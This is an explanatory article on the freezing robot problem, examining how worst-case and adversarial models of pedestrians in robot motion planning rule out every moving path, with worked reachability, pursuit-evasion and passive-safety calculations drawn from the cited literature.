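# The freezing robot problem and the cost of modelling people as adversaries

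## What the freezing robot problem is

The freezing robot problem is a failure of robot navigation around people. The planner rates every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, although a workable path usually exists. The standard example is a robot carrying food to a table across a university cafeteria at noon. Students are crossing in all directions between the pizza bar, the soda fountain and the cashier. Within a few seconds, somebody could step into any path the robot might take, so no path passes the safety check and the robot stands still. A student starting from the same spot would set off, and the others would shift half a step to make room.

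The cafeteria example comes from the California Institute of Technology. In *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments*, Du Toit and Burdick (2010) used a robot delivering food during the lunch rush to illustrate a setting where nobody can predict human paths with any certainty. The problem got its name the same year. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) observed that once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, existing planners reject all forward paths and the robot "freezes in place (or performs unnecessary maneuvers)". They called this suboptimal because a feasible path typically exists, so the term doesn't cover a robot that stops at a locked door because it has no way through.

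People tend to leave out the words in brackets when they repeat the definition, but those words cover much of the harm. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows a cafeteria run in which the robot swerved so far to make way for people that it hit the wall. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) criticise the field for treating freezing as a complete stop that happens only at very high crowd densities. They cite one experiment in which performance had already worsened threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not stop completely until 0.55. Their everyday example is an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. They also want to widen the concept to include robots that push into foot traffic too fast. Creeping fits the 2010 wording reasonably well, but pushing in looks like a different fault,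 and a term that covered both would be less useful.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a borderline case. Its planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but its scoring sometimes favours trajectories with hardly any forward progress, so the robot waits for the crowd to clear. The paper distinguishes this from classical freezing, where no collision-free path is available at that moment. The robot stands still in both cases, but the repair differs, because here an engineer could change the scoring and leave the safety check alone.

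### How a robot plans among people

Most planners in this literature use *receding-horizon planning*. The planner predicts where everyone will be over the next few seconds and computes the best path for the robot for that period, but the robot follows only the first small part of it. When new sensor readings arrive, the planner discards the rest of the path and plans again, typically several times a second. Engineers accept this compromise because the full problem, working out in advance a response to every possible sequence of observations, is intractable with many people in the room.

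Trautman writes the quantity to minimise as an average cost:

J(r | z) = ∫ c(r, h₁, …, hₙ) p(h₁, …, hₙ | z) dh

Here r is a candidate path for the robot, h₁ to hₙ are the paths of the n people, and z is everything the sensors have observed so far. The cost c adds the length of the robot's path to the penalties for collisions, and p is the predicted probability of the people's paths. At each cycle the planner picks the r with the lowest J. Because r appears in the cost but not in p, the robot's path has no effect on where people walk in this formula.

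Replanning can correct a poor plan, but only if the robot moves. In one of Du Toit and Burdick's simulations, with a single static obstacle, a standard planner's first path veered away from the obstacle and never reached the goal. The robot still drove close to a good path because it corrected its plan with each new measurement. But if no plan that involves moving passes the safety check, the robot stays still and replans from the same spot, so it depends on the crowd to change first.

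A safety check can't rely on distance alone. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot can be some way from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it, because of its speed or the direction it faces. The check needs to determine whether the robot can still continue safely. Around moving people, that depends on what they might do next, which a planner can represent in two quite different ways.

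### Probabilities and bare lists

The standard textbook treatment is by LaValle, in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of *Planning Algorithms* (2006). LaValle imagines the robot playing a game against "nature", which here means the people around it. Under a *probabilistic* model, somebody has gathered statistics on what nature does, and the robot takes the action with the lowest average cost. Under a *nondeterministic* model there are no statistics, only a list Θ of the things nature might do. (In everyday speech the word suggests randomness. In this usage there are no probabilities at all.) One reasonable rule is then to assume the worst:

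u* = argmin over u of [ max over θ in Θ of L(u, θ) ]

For each possible action u, the robot finds the human action θ that makes the loss L largest, then chooses the u whose largest loss is smallest. The robot plans as if the human were an opponent who knew its move in advance and chose the most harmful response.

In *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, a later section of the book, LaValle shows how odd the results of worst-case reasoning can be. A friend offers someone either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros, which has a small chance of bouncing. A person who plans for the worst case takes the 1 euro, even if the friend is rich and scrupulous, because the model has no way to represent that information. On average, the cheque is worth more unless it bounces more than 99.9% of the time.

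In the cafeteria, a man at the soda fountain might step backwards into the robot's path. Suppose good data show that this happens once in a thousand passes. A planner that tolerates a 1% chance of collision drives on. A planner that has only a list of possible actions, without probabilities, must treat the step backwards as if it happened every time. The robot can get past him only if that action is removed from the list, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the times when he does step back. LaValle finds the same problem with a sonar sensor whose errors are occasionally unlimited. The sensor is useless under worst-case reasoning if the designer includes those errors, but the "guaranteed" performance may fail in practice if the designer leaves them out.

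Designers might still choose the list, mostly because the probabilities may be missing or wrong. LaValle thinks the nondeterministic model may suit better where valid statistics are unavailable, and warns against filling the gap by calling all actions equally likely. But he also observes that for nearly any worst-case decision, there is a set of probabilities that would have produced it. An averaging planner would also take the 1 euro if it put the chance of a bounced cheque at 0.999999. So a worst-case robot moves through the cafeteria *as if* it were nearly certain that people will do the most harmful thing they can. Its designers need not believe this, and may only want a guarantee that doesn't depend on their beliefs about people.

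### Three causes under one name

Papers that use the term disagree about what causes freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which overly conservative predictions together block every movement. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, points to the enlarged zones that planners put around pedestrians for safety. Trautman and Krause held that freezing had little to do with the uncertainty of the predictions and came from leaving out cooperation. These accounts mix three things that an engineer can change separately: how widely the predictions spread, whether the plan must work even under the worst human action, and whether the model lets people react to the robot.

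Du Toit and Burdick's simulations isolate the effect of spread in the predicted positions. Two agents approach the robot side by side, their centres four metres apart, and all three bodies are discs of half a metre radius. The robot has plenty of room to pass between the agents. But if the planner ignores future measurements, its uncertainty grows. With the noise levels in the simulation, the standard deviation of an agent's predicted position rises from 0.1 metres to about 1 metre in five seconds. The safety rule allows a 1% chance of collision with each agent at each step. When the combined variance is 0.01 square metres, that rule keeps the centres about 1 metre apart, barely more than touching distance. At 1 square metre, the required distance is about 2.8 metres, but a robot on the midline is only 2 metres from each agent's centre. The planner therefore finds no safe path between the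 agents and sends the robot around both.

They fixed this by having the planner assume that future measurements will arrive, which keeps the spread small, and the robot then went between the agents. In 72% of 200 further simulations with agents crossing the robot's path, the new planner found a shorter route than the old one. The agents never reacted to the robot under either planner, and neither planner guarded against a worst case, so the spread alone had caused the detours.

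The *worst-case requirement* is different, and better statistics do not relax it. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) gives the example of a robot car that would have to keep a very large distance from an adversarial human driver to rule out an accident. The paper concludes that safety against such a driver is either impossible or seriously harmful to performance. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) raises a similar problem with predictors that cover every position a person could reach. They typically use no data to update the human model, and they make the robot much less efficient. Such a prediction would stay the same even after a thousand hours of film showing that nobody in this cafeteria ever lunges at a robot.

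The remaining assumption is that *people ignore the robot*, which Trautman argues produces freezing even when prediction is perfect. If the planner knows every future path exactly, the average in the formula above reduces to the cost of moving the robot through a fixed set of paths, and as more people enter the room, those paths fill the floor. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around them, though they would have opened a gap if it had kept coming. Sun and colleagues describe a thought experiment with only one pedestrian, in which the robot and the pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both, but the planner predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through and leave no space, so the robot dodges.

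The other two causes can still freeze a robot when its model includes human reactions. Du Toit and Burdick considered labelling agents "cooperative", "neutral" or "combative", and expected older types of planner to do worse with such models because richer behaviour adds uncertainty and so constrains the problem further. A robot may have good reason to expect people to make way and still be stuck because it cannot predict which way they will move. LaValle's spiteful opponent, the worst case, also responds closely to the robot, but with hostile intent. Adding human reactions to a worst-case model therefore does not open a path unless someone also rules out hostile reactions.

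Trautman and Krause's claim that predictive uncertainty has "little to do" with freezing is thus too strong as a general statement, and Trautman concedes in his thesis that controlling the spread works up to a certain crowd density. Assuming that people will cooperate does not always prevent freezing either. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) tested optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a widely used method which assumes that everyone does a share of the avoiding. It stayed safe but often froze in dense crowds, because no collision-free velocity was left to choose. Crowding alone does not seem to explain this, since a learned policy that Zhang and colleagues trained reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes, with up to 21 pedestrians in a square three metres on a side. However, the learned policy's bolder movement led to more collisions, and it reached the goal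 without one in only 86% of episodes.

Engineers can reduce excessive spread with better prediction, and replace the assumption that people are oblivious with a model of interaction. The worst-case requirement is harder to remove because designers usually include it deliberately, to prove that the robot will not hit anyone. If they exclude a human action, the proof no longer covers it. It remains an open question whether worst-case treatment of people is the right basis for a safety proof if it makes the robot useless.

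The same question arises for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes equipping them with a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within that model. Where the model has to include people, the paper suggests treating their behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the certificate must hold for every behaviour the model allows.

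## How worst-case models of people rule out every moving plan

If a guarantee has to hold for every behaviour on a list, the planner must check the robot's path against all of them. Some planners fix the whole path in advance and compare it with every place people could have reached by each moment. Others treat the encounter as a game in which the robot can change course as it sees what people do. Either method can leave the robot with no permitted way forward, though for somewhat different reasons.

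### Everywhere a person could be

A person's *forward reachable set* contains every place they could be at a given future time if they can take any action the model allows. The simplest model lets people walk in any direction at any speed up to v and turn instantly. After t seconds, a person's centre could be anywhere in a disc of radius vt around the starting point. The robot's centre has to stay a further distance R away, where R is the sum of the robot's and the person's radii, so the planner treats a disc of radius R + vt as off limits.

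A single disc is easy to drive around, but a room full of people quickly closes the floor. Suppose people stand at random, with d people per square metre on average. A spot is still open at time t only if nobody now stands within R + vt of it. On average, dπ(R + vt)² people stand in a circle of that size. When people are scattered at random and the average is m, the chance of finding nobody is exp(−m). The share of the floor that stays open is therefore

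open share = exp(−dπ(R + vt)²)

For R = 0.5 metres and v = 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the formula gives these shares:

| Seconds ahead | Radius of each disc | Open at 0.1 people per m² | Open at 0.2 | Open at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m | 92% | 85% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 m | 61% | 37% | 7% |
| 1 | 2 m | 28% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3.5 m | 2% | 0.05% | practically 0% |

At a density of 0.1 people per square metre, a quiet room with ten square metres for each person, almost all of the floor is closed within two seconds. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second can reach about 12.6 square metres of floor in that time, and on average only about a quarter of a square metre of it is open. With half as many people, the open share takes roughly one second longer to fall to 2%. Real people tend to bunch together, which leaves more floor open than random scatter does, but the discs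 grow so fast that bunching only delays the closure.

The robot's current position is as likely to be closed as any other, so the check, applied strictly, also rejects standing still. Designers usually avoid this by counting a stationary robot as safe, and the robot then stops because it has no other option.

This can happen without anyone doing anything odd. The planner rules out each spot because somebody could reach it, and different people block different spots. Together, the discs of positions they could reach cover the whole floor, although the people could occupy only a small part of it at once.

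The disc is a crude model because nobody turns or speeds up instantly. A more careful calculation tracks speeds as well as positions and builds up the set one time step at a time. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024), which deals with a car joining a stream of traffic, does this for each surrounding vehicle:

Sᵢ = (A Sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ B U) ∩ X

Here Sᵢ is the set of positions and speeds that the other car could have at step i, starting from the single measured state. The matrix A advances each state by one step. U is the set of allowed accelerations, and the matrix B converts them into changes of position and speed. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The intersection with X removes impossible states, such as speeds above the maximum. The planner then keeps only the positions and adds the shape of the car's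 body to get the region the car might occupy.

Inertia keeps a car's reachable set small at first, but the set grows quickly. If the driver may brake or accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the stretch of lane where the car could be is 3 metres long after one second and 27 metres long after three, plus the length of the car. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes two automated vehicles approaching a zebra crossing while one pedestrian crosses. Conventional methods overestimate the pedestrian's reachable set so much that neither vehicle can proceed without entering it.

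Looking less far ahead helps in some situations. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety system, which computes everywhere the driver's car could be in the next 500 milliseconds and checks whether a detected object lies inside that region. This works in town, below 35 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the region becomes too large and the system would intervene far too often. Looking only a short way ahead also has limits for a robot in a crowd, because a path that is clear for half a second may lead to a place with no safe way to continue.

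### The same growth in a probabilistic planner

A planner that uses probabilities can run out of floor in much the same way. Many planners track people with a *Kalman filter*, which keeps a best estimate of each person's position and velocity along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how uncertain the estimate is. As Trautman sets out, the filter predicts one step ahead by computing

Σ′ = A Σ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

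The term A Σ Aᵀ carries the present uncertainty forward, so uncertainty about a person's velocity becomes uncertainty about their position. The term F W Fᵀ adds new uncertainty, because people speed up, slow down and turn. Without new measurements to shrink Σ, the uncertainty about position grows with every step of the prediction. The prediction soon gives little information about where anyone will be unless W is small, which requires a very good model of how people walk.

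Suppose the filter knows a person's position to within 0.1 metres and their velocity to within 0.5 metres per second (one standard deviation along each axis), and the W term is zero. After t seconds the standard deviation of the position is √(0.1² + (0.5t)²), which is 0.51 metres after one second and 1.0 metre after two. A circle that contains the person with 99% probability has a radius of about three standard deviations, or roughly 1.5 metres after one second and 3 metres after two. The reachable disc of a person with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second is almost the same size.

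The probabilistic circle is centred on the person's expected position, and Du Toit and Burdick kept it small by having their planner account for future measurements. A worst-case planner can similarly account for the robot's ability to react to what it later sees, which turns the check into a game.

### Letting the robot react

A corridor has a long table down the middle and an aisle on each side. A person is coming from the far end, and their only allowed actions are to walk down the left aisle or the right one. The robot needs to travel in the opposite direction. A fixed plan through either aisle fails if the person takes that aisle, so a planner that must commit now finds no safe path. But if the planner can take the robot's later reactions into account, the robot can drive up to the table, see which aisle the person has taken and use the other. The guarantee is as strong as before, since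 the robot is safe against both actions.

The fixed-plan check takes no account of the robot's constant replanning, because it asks whether the whole path would be safe if the robot followed it blindly. Over two steps, with robot actions u₁ and u₂ and human actions d₁ and d₂, the two checks compute

- fixed plan: max over u₁, u₂ of [ min over d₁, d₂ of the safety margin ]
- reactive plan: max over u₁ of [ min over d₁ of { max over u₂ of ( min over d₂ of the safety margin ) } ]

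In the reactive version, the robot chooses u₂ after seeing d₁. It can always ignore d₁ and follow the fixed plan, so being able to react cannot reduce its guaranteed margin. In the corridor, it makes an impossible task easy.

*Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability* extends the reactive calculation to any number of steps. It takes part of its name from Rufus Isaacs, the mathematician who developed the theory of pursuit games. The 2026 version by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, uses separate time steps:

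V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

The state x contains everything relevant about the present, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the people. The margin g(x) is negative when something has gone wrong. For collisions, it could be the gap between the robot's body and the nearest person's. The robot chooses u from the actions its motors allow, the people choose d from the allowed action set, and f gives the state one step later. V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the robot acts as well as possible and the people act as harmfully as they can.

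The safe set is exactly the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. V(x) is the smaller of two numbers, so if it is zero or more, both numbers are. This means there is no collision now, and the robot has some action u that keeps V at zero or more whatever the people do. The same reasoning applies at every later state, so the robot can avoid collisions forever. If V(x) is negative, people have replies on the list that lead to a collision whatever the robot does.

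A safety filter can use V to check any action u that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. It lets u through if V(f(x, u, d)) is zero or more for every allowed d. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the best worst case. In these terms, a robot freezes when every action that would bring it closer to its goal fails the test.

The result depends on who moves first. In each time step the robot chooses its action and then the people respond. Oh and colleagues describe this as an informational advantage for the disturbance, their general term for whatever opposes the controller. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (Sah, Banday and Keshavan, 2026) discusses an older definition in which the obstacle chooses its whole manoeuvre knowing the robot's entire future course. The robot is then following a fixed plan again, and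 the obstacle has at least as much power as in the step-by-step game.

The exact safe set is as large as possible, so it is only as cautious as the list of human actions and the order of moves require. If a robot still freezes after an exact calculation, better mathematics won't get it moving, because under the model a person could force a collision.

### A chase on an open floor

The simplest version of the game has one robot and one person on an unlimited floor, and both can turn instantly. The robot's top speed is v_robot, the person's is v_human, and their centres are D apart. The robot's best move is to drive directly away, and the person's most harmful reply is to walk directly after it. If the person is faster, the gap shrinks by v_human − v_robot every second, so over T seconds

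V = D − R − (v_human − v_robot)T

The robot is unsafe whenever it starts closer than R + (v_human − v_robot)T. If a person walks at 1.5 metres per second, the robot drives at 1 metre per second, and R is again 0.5 metres, the robot needs a starting distance of 1.5 metres to stay safe for two seconds, 5.5 metres for ten seconds, and 30.5 metres for a minute. With no time limit, no distance is enough and the safe set is empty. Reacting to the person doesn't help here either, since a robot that commits to a straight line away from them does equally well.

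Most indoor robots are slower than a person in a hurry, so this is the normal case. To avoid ruling out every moving plan, a designer has to look only a few seconds ahead, count a stopped robot as safe, or exclude determined pursuers from the model.

A robot that is as fast as a person can always escape one person by driving away, but several people can still catch it if they surround it. When the two speeds are equal, the T term vanishes and the formula requires only that the robot and the person aren't already touching.

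*k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (2011) reports a well-known result for the classical game, where a single pursuer's touch is enough for capture. The pursuers can catch an evader if and only if it starts inside the *convex hull* of their positions, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them all. If the robot is outside the hull, some straight line through its position has all the pursuers on one side, and the robot can escape by driving away from them at right angles to that line.

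High-school geometry is enough to prove the capture. Suppose the robot and its pursuers all move at speed v. At each moment, each pursuer splits the robot's velocity into a part along the line between them and a part across it. The pursuer copies the part across, which keeps the robot in the same compass direction, and uses the rest of its speed to close in. If the robot is moving away from that pursuer, the gap stays the same. If the robot is moving towards the pursuer at speed c, the gap shrinks at 2c. A robot inside the hull is surrounded by pursuers, so any movement brings it towards at least one of them, and no gap ever widens.

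With three pursuers spaced evenly around the robot, the three gaps together shrink by at least 1.73v per second, whatever the robot does. If each pursuer starts 3 metres from touching the robot and everybody moves at 1.5 metres per second, the gaps add up to 9 metres and shrink by at least 2.6 metres per second, so one of the three touches the robot within three and a half seconds. The pursuers' strategy requires each of them to see the robot's velocity before choosing its own, which is the advantage the Isaacs recursion gives people at every step.

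*Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) studies how pursuers can keep an evader enclosed without knowing its strategy. It divides the hull formed by the pursuers into triangles, each with the evader at one corner and two neighbouring pursuers at the others. The evader can escape only when one of these triangles shrinks to zero area, which means the evader is on the line between two neighbours and crossing it faster than they can shift it. A robot in a crowd would have to escape by moving quickly through the gap between two people, which a planner that models both as adversaries will not allow.

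The convex hull also appears in a navigation method for real pedestrians. *COVID-Robot* (2020) describes Frozone, a planner designed to reduce freezing. Frozone identifies the pedestrians most likely to block the robot, predicts where they will be, and calls the convex hull of those positions the "potential freezing zone". If the robot gets too close to these people, Frozone steers it away from the zone. The planner doesn't assume that anyone is hunting the robot. It uses the hull because the robot should avoid spaces with people on all sides.

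### Why a crowd becomes a hunting party

The minimum in the recursion introduces the assumption that pedestrians conspire against the robot, even though no designer writes it down. With n people in the room, d is a combination of actions (d₁, …, dₙ), one for each person, and the worst case is the worst combination. If the list lets each person walk in any direction, the permitted combinations at every step include one in which everyone makes the move that best helps to trap the robot. They needn't communicate to do this. The three pursuers in the chase each follow their own rule without talking to the others, but all three have to be hunting the robot at the same time.

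This is a much stronger assumption than that any one person might be hostile. When the speeds are equal, the robot could evade any one of the three pursuers indefinitely, so the state is unsafe only because they can act together. Suppose that each person would chase a robot one time in a hundred, independently of the others. Three particular people would then all do so one time in a million. Neither probability changes a worst-case plan, just as it made no difference how rarely the man at the soda fountain steps backwards.

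One reason to keep such combinations is that people sometimes act together, as when a group of teenagers decides to box in a delivery robot, and the calculation's assumption of independence then fails. But a robot designed to allow for these combinations must also allow for them in ordinary crowds, where they can rule out every moving plan.

### How engineers compute these games

The standard way to solve the recursion is to lay a grid over all possible states and compute V at every grid point, working backwards from the final moment. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. A wheeled robot might need two quantities for position, one for speed and one for heading. At 50 values each, the grid has about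 6 million points. Each person adds at least two quantities, so a grid for ten people would have roughly 6 × 10⁴⁰ points. Nobody computes the full game for a crowd this way. The methods engineers use instead affect how cautious the robot is and what its guarantee covers.

One method is to solve the game for a single person and reuse the solution for everyone the robot detects. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, Hu, Siu and Chen (2026) did this for an indoor robot. They modelled the human as a pursuer who moves at 0.8 metres per second and can turn instantly, whereas the robot needs time to accelerate and turns at no more than half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second. They computed V in advance for every relative position of the human and robot. During the path search, the planner looks up V for each candidate state and each detected person, and discards the state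 if any of the values is unsafe.

Hu and colleagues write that assuming people are adversaries can make the robot overly conservative in practice. They add that using unsafe sets purely as hard constraints may lead to deadlock, because a filter can reject intermediate moves the robot needs to reach its goal. Their own rule uses a parameter to limit how fast the safety value may fall from one step to the next. If the limit is too strict, the planner may discard every candidate state, so they vary the parameter, making the rule stricter when the robot is close to a person or facing one.

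A simulation study tested three planners with people who walked in a straight line and never reacted to the robot. The first planner treated each person as a fixed obstacle at their current position. The second discarded only the states inside the unsafe set, and the third, the strictest, also limited how fast the safety value could fall. In a head-on encounter, the strictest planner succeeded in all five runs and the other two failed in all five. In a patrol that repeatedly crossed a stream of walkers, the strictest planner took 39.85 seconds on average and the second took 31.17 seconds, and neither failed in five runs. The first planner took 30.41 seconds but succeeded only once.

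Under the stricter rule, the robot took 28% longer on the patrol but succeeded in the head-on test, where it failed under the less strict rule. There were only five runs of each. The head-on failure is a little surprising, since in theory a robot outside the unsafe set always has an escape. Hu and colleagues explain that the less strict planner began its evasive move too late for a robot that turns so slowly. The fixed time horizon may have contributed, because a state that is safe for the next few seconds can lead to one that isn't.

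Derajić reports a method that made a simulated robot safer without long detours. The method learns an unsafe region around each pedestrian and then merges the regions. Each region is shaped like a teardrop that points along the direction of relative motion and grows with relative speed. The method was tested in crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians, with 100 scenarios for each. With 5 pedestrians, its success rate was about 5 percentage points above that of the best competing method. With 15, it succeeded in about 82% of scenarios, compared with 64% for the best competitor. Path lengths and travel times were similar to those of the other methods.

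Checking the robot's plan against each person separately also ignores the possibility that several people could trap it together. Three people around the robot, each as fast as it is, could catch it together even if it passes the check for each of them. Ignoring this possibility makes the robot more useful, probably without much real risk in an ordinary crowd. But the guarantee doesn't cover every combination of actions that the model allows, so a designer can't advertise it as protection against the whole crowd.

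Another way to avoid the grid is to train a neural network to approximate V. Feng and colleagues trained one backwards from the final moment in short stretches of time, and tested it on problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also used the method to train a collision-avoidance filter that takes over 16,000 sensor inputs, and ran it on a small physical racing car. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend grid methods when the state has few dimensions and the equations of motion are known, and learned methods when there are many dimensions. However, a learned V is an approximation, so the proof from the exact recursion does not apply without further checks.

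How a filter intervenes can matter as much as the model behind it. Oh and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state and trained an adversary to disturb it in the most harmful way. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A filter that does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely raised this to 38%, but it often prevented any real forward progress. Their new filter makes small corrections earlier, choosing the action closest to the intended one that doesn't let the safety value fall too fast. With it, the robot stayed safe in every trial and kept walking. The adversary represented physical disturbances rather than a pedestrian, but the result suggests that engineers can recover some of the lost usefulness without excluding any behaviour from the worst-case model.

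Sah and colleagues replace solving the game with a comparison of two numbers, both in metres per second squared. The first measures how hard the obstacle can manoeuvre, and equals its maximum acceleration plus the product of its top speed and maximum turning rate. The second measures the robot's ability to accelerate or to steer, whichever is weaker. The proof requires the robot's number to exceed the obstacle's by a margin. In their simulations, the robot's number was 1.40 and the obstacles' was 0.98.

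A pedestrian would score higher than those obstacles. Someone who walks at 1.5 metres per second and can turn through a right angle in one second scores about 2.4 from turning alone, so the proof wouldn't apply to this robot among ordinary walkers. The requirement is stricter than necessary, though. Sah and colleagues sampled states on the edge of the certified region and found none that contradicted the proof, but the robot's score could fall far below the required level before problems appeared. Even against obstacles that scored up to 2.5, about half the sampled states remained defensible until the robot's score dropped to between 0.4 and 0.9.

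Their results also show why engineers model obstacles as adversaries. The standard method they compared against assumes that obstacles keep a constant velocity. With 15 obstacles that turned and changed speed but had no hostile intent, its safety condition failed in 54% of trials, and the robot collided in 10%. Every version of the adversarial method reduced both kinds of failure when some of the obstacles were hostile.

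With several obstacles, each one rules out some of the robot's actions, and sometimes no action is left. This robot can't freeze by stopping, because the proof requires it to keep moving at 1 metre per second or more (it steers by rolling, so it can't turn while stationary). When no permitted action is left, the controller has no certified answer. This happened more often as the number of hostile obstacles rose, even though 15 obstacles in an arena of 62 by 24 metres is only about one per hundred square metres, a tenth of the density of the quiet room above. Sah and colleagues therefore built two softer versions, which keep the constant-velocity rule as a hard limit but only penalise breaches of the adversarial one. The softer versions have no worst-case proof, but they collided less often than the strict version, probably because they nearly always had an action to take.

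## Stopping as the fallback, and what a proof of safe stopping leaves out

Designers cannot guarantee that nobody will ever walk into a robot, because a person who wants to bump into it can do so even if it is bolted to the floor. They therefore guarantee less, usually that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. Verified designs depend on the robot's ability to stop, which most ground robots have.

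### When a collision is already certain

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, gave that name to states from which the robot will eventually collide whatever it does. LaValle's example, in *The region of inevitable collision*, another section of *Planning Algorithms*, is a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle hasn't hit the wall yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision. At low speeds there are hardly any such states beyond the collisions themselves, but their number grows sharply with speed.

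Braking can keep a robot from hitting a wall, but braking alone doesn't protect it from an object that keeps approaching. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, calculates the distance needed in each case for a robot on a straight line. A robot with speed v and maximum acceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop before a wall. If an object keeps approaching at a steady speed u, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is moving backwards at u, which requires a starting gap of (v + u)²/2a. If both speeds are 1 metre per second and a is 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs half a metre for the wall and two metres for the object. It must then continue reversing for as long as the object keeps approaching.

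Fraichard also argues that a planner must, in general, look ahead without a time limit, because a collision may lie just beyond any limit the designer chooses. This is unworkable around people under a worst-case model, because their reachable sets keep growing. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, cite exceptions, such as a robot several times faster than everything around it. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes a method that guarantees safety with no time limit in two special cases, but acknowledges that such a guarantee is impossible in general.

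The test can be too strict even when the planner has better predictions. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that in crowds the set of inevitable collision states is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait too much. They replace the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, which gives up the guarantee.

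### Passive safety

Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee, passive safety, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, call a state passively safe if the robot has at least one braking manoeuvre that avoids collisions until it has stopped, regardless of what happens afterwards.

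A robot can meet this guarantee because its planner only has to look ahead for as long as the robot takes to brake. Bouraine and colleagues built a planner that works as a safety filter with braking as its fallback. At fixed intervals it chooses a new command, considering only those that leave a clear braking manoeuvre available afterwards. If the robot starts from rest, the planner always has such a command, because it can use the next piece of the braking manoeuvre it checked at the previous step. The guarantee therefore holds at every step, whatever people do within the assumed limit on their speed.

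The same planner accounts for people it can't see by treating every point on the edge of its field of view as a person who might come out at top speed. Checking the edge is enough because anyone hidden behind it must cross it first. A blind corner can therefore slow the robot as much as a visible person standing there.

If everything that moves is passively safe, no collisions happen, because every collision involves something moving. People don't follow this rule, but they do avoid robots. Fraichard conjectured in 2007 that museum tour-guide robots, whose planners treated moving visitors as stationary, had avoided collisions only because the visitors kept out of their way.

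Under this definition, a robot at rest is always safe, wherever it has stopped. Bouraine and colleagues note that this is true even if the robot is in a collision at that moment. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives on to a railway track. This is passively safe because the robot has time to stop before the train hits it, but the train may not have time to stop.

They therefore define a stronger property, *passive friendly safety*. If a collision happens, the robot must be at rest, and the other party must have had time to stop if it had wanted to. Suppose that the others move at up to V, react within τ seconds and can brake at b_other or better. When the robot comes to rest, its distance from them must then be more than

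V²/(2 b_other) + τV

For a cyclist who rides at 5 metres per second, reacts within a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, this comes to about 9.2 metres. The designer has to know more about other people than passive safety requires, and also rely on their goodwill. The calculation treats the cyclist as an adversary until the robot stops, and after that it only ensures that a cyclist who wants to avoid the collision can do so.

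### Machine-checked proofs for ground robots

The most thorough proofs of these properties are in Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They proved fifteen theorems with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. Their basic model repeats a loop in which the obstacle picks a velocity, the robot picks an acceleration and a curve, and both then move for up to ε seconds, the robot's longest reaction time.

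For passive safety, the proofs assume very little about obstacles, only that they move continuously and never faster than V. An obstacle may reverse direction in an instant, and its aims don't matter. The robot is a point that drives forwards along arcs. It may always brake as hard as it can, and once it has stopped it may always stay where it is. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds

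v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

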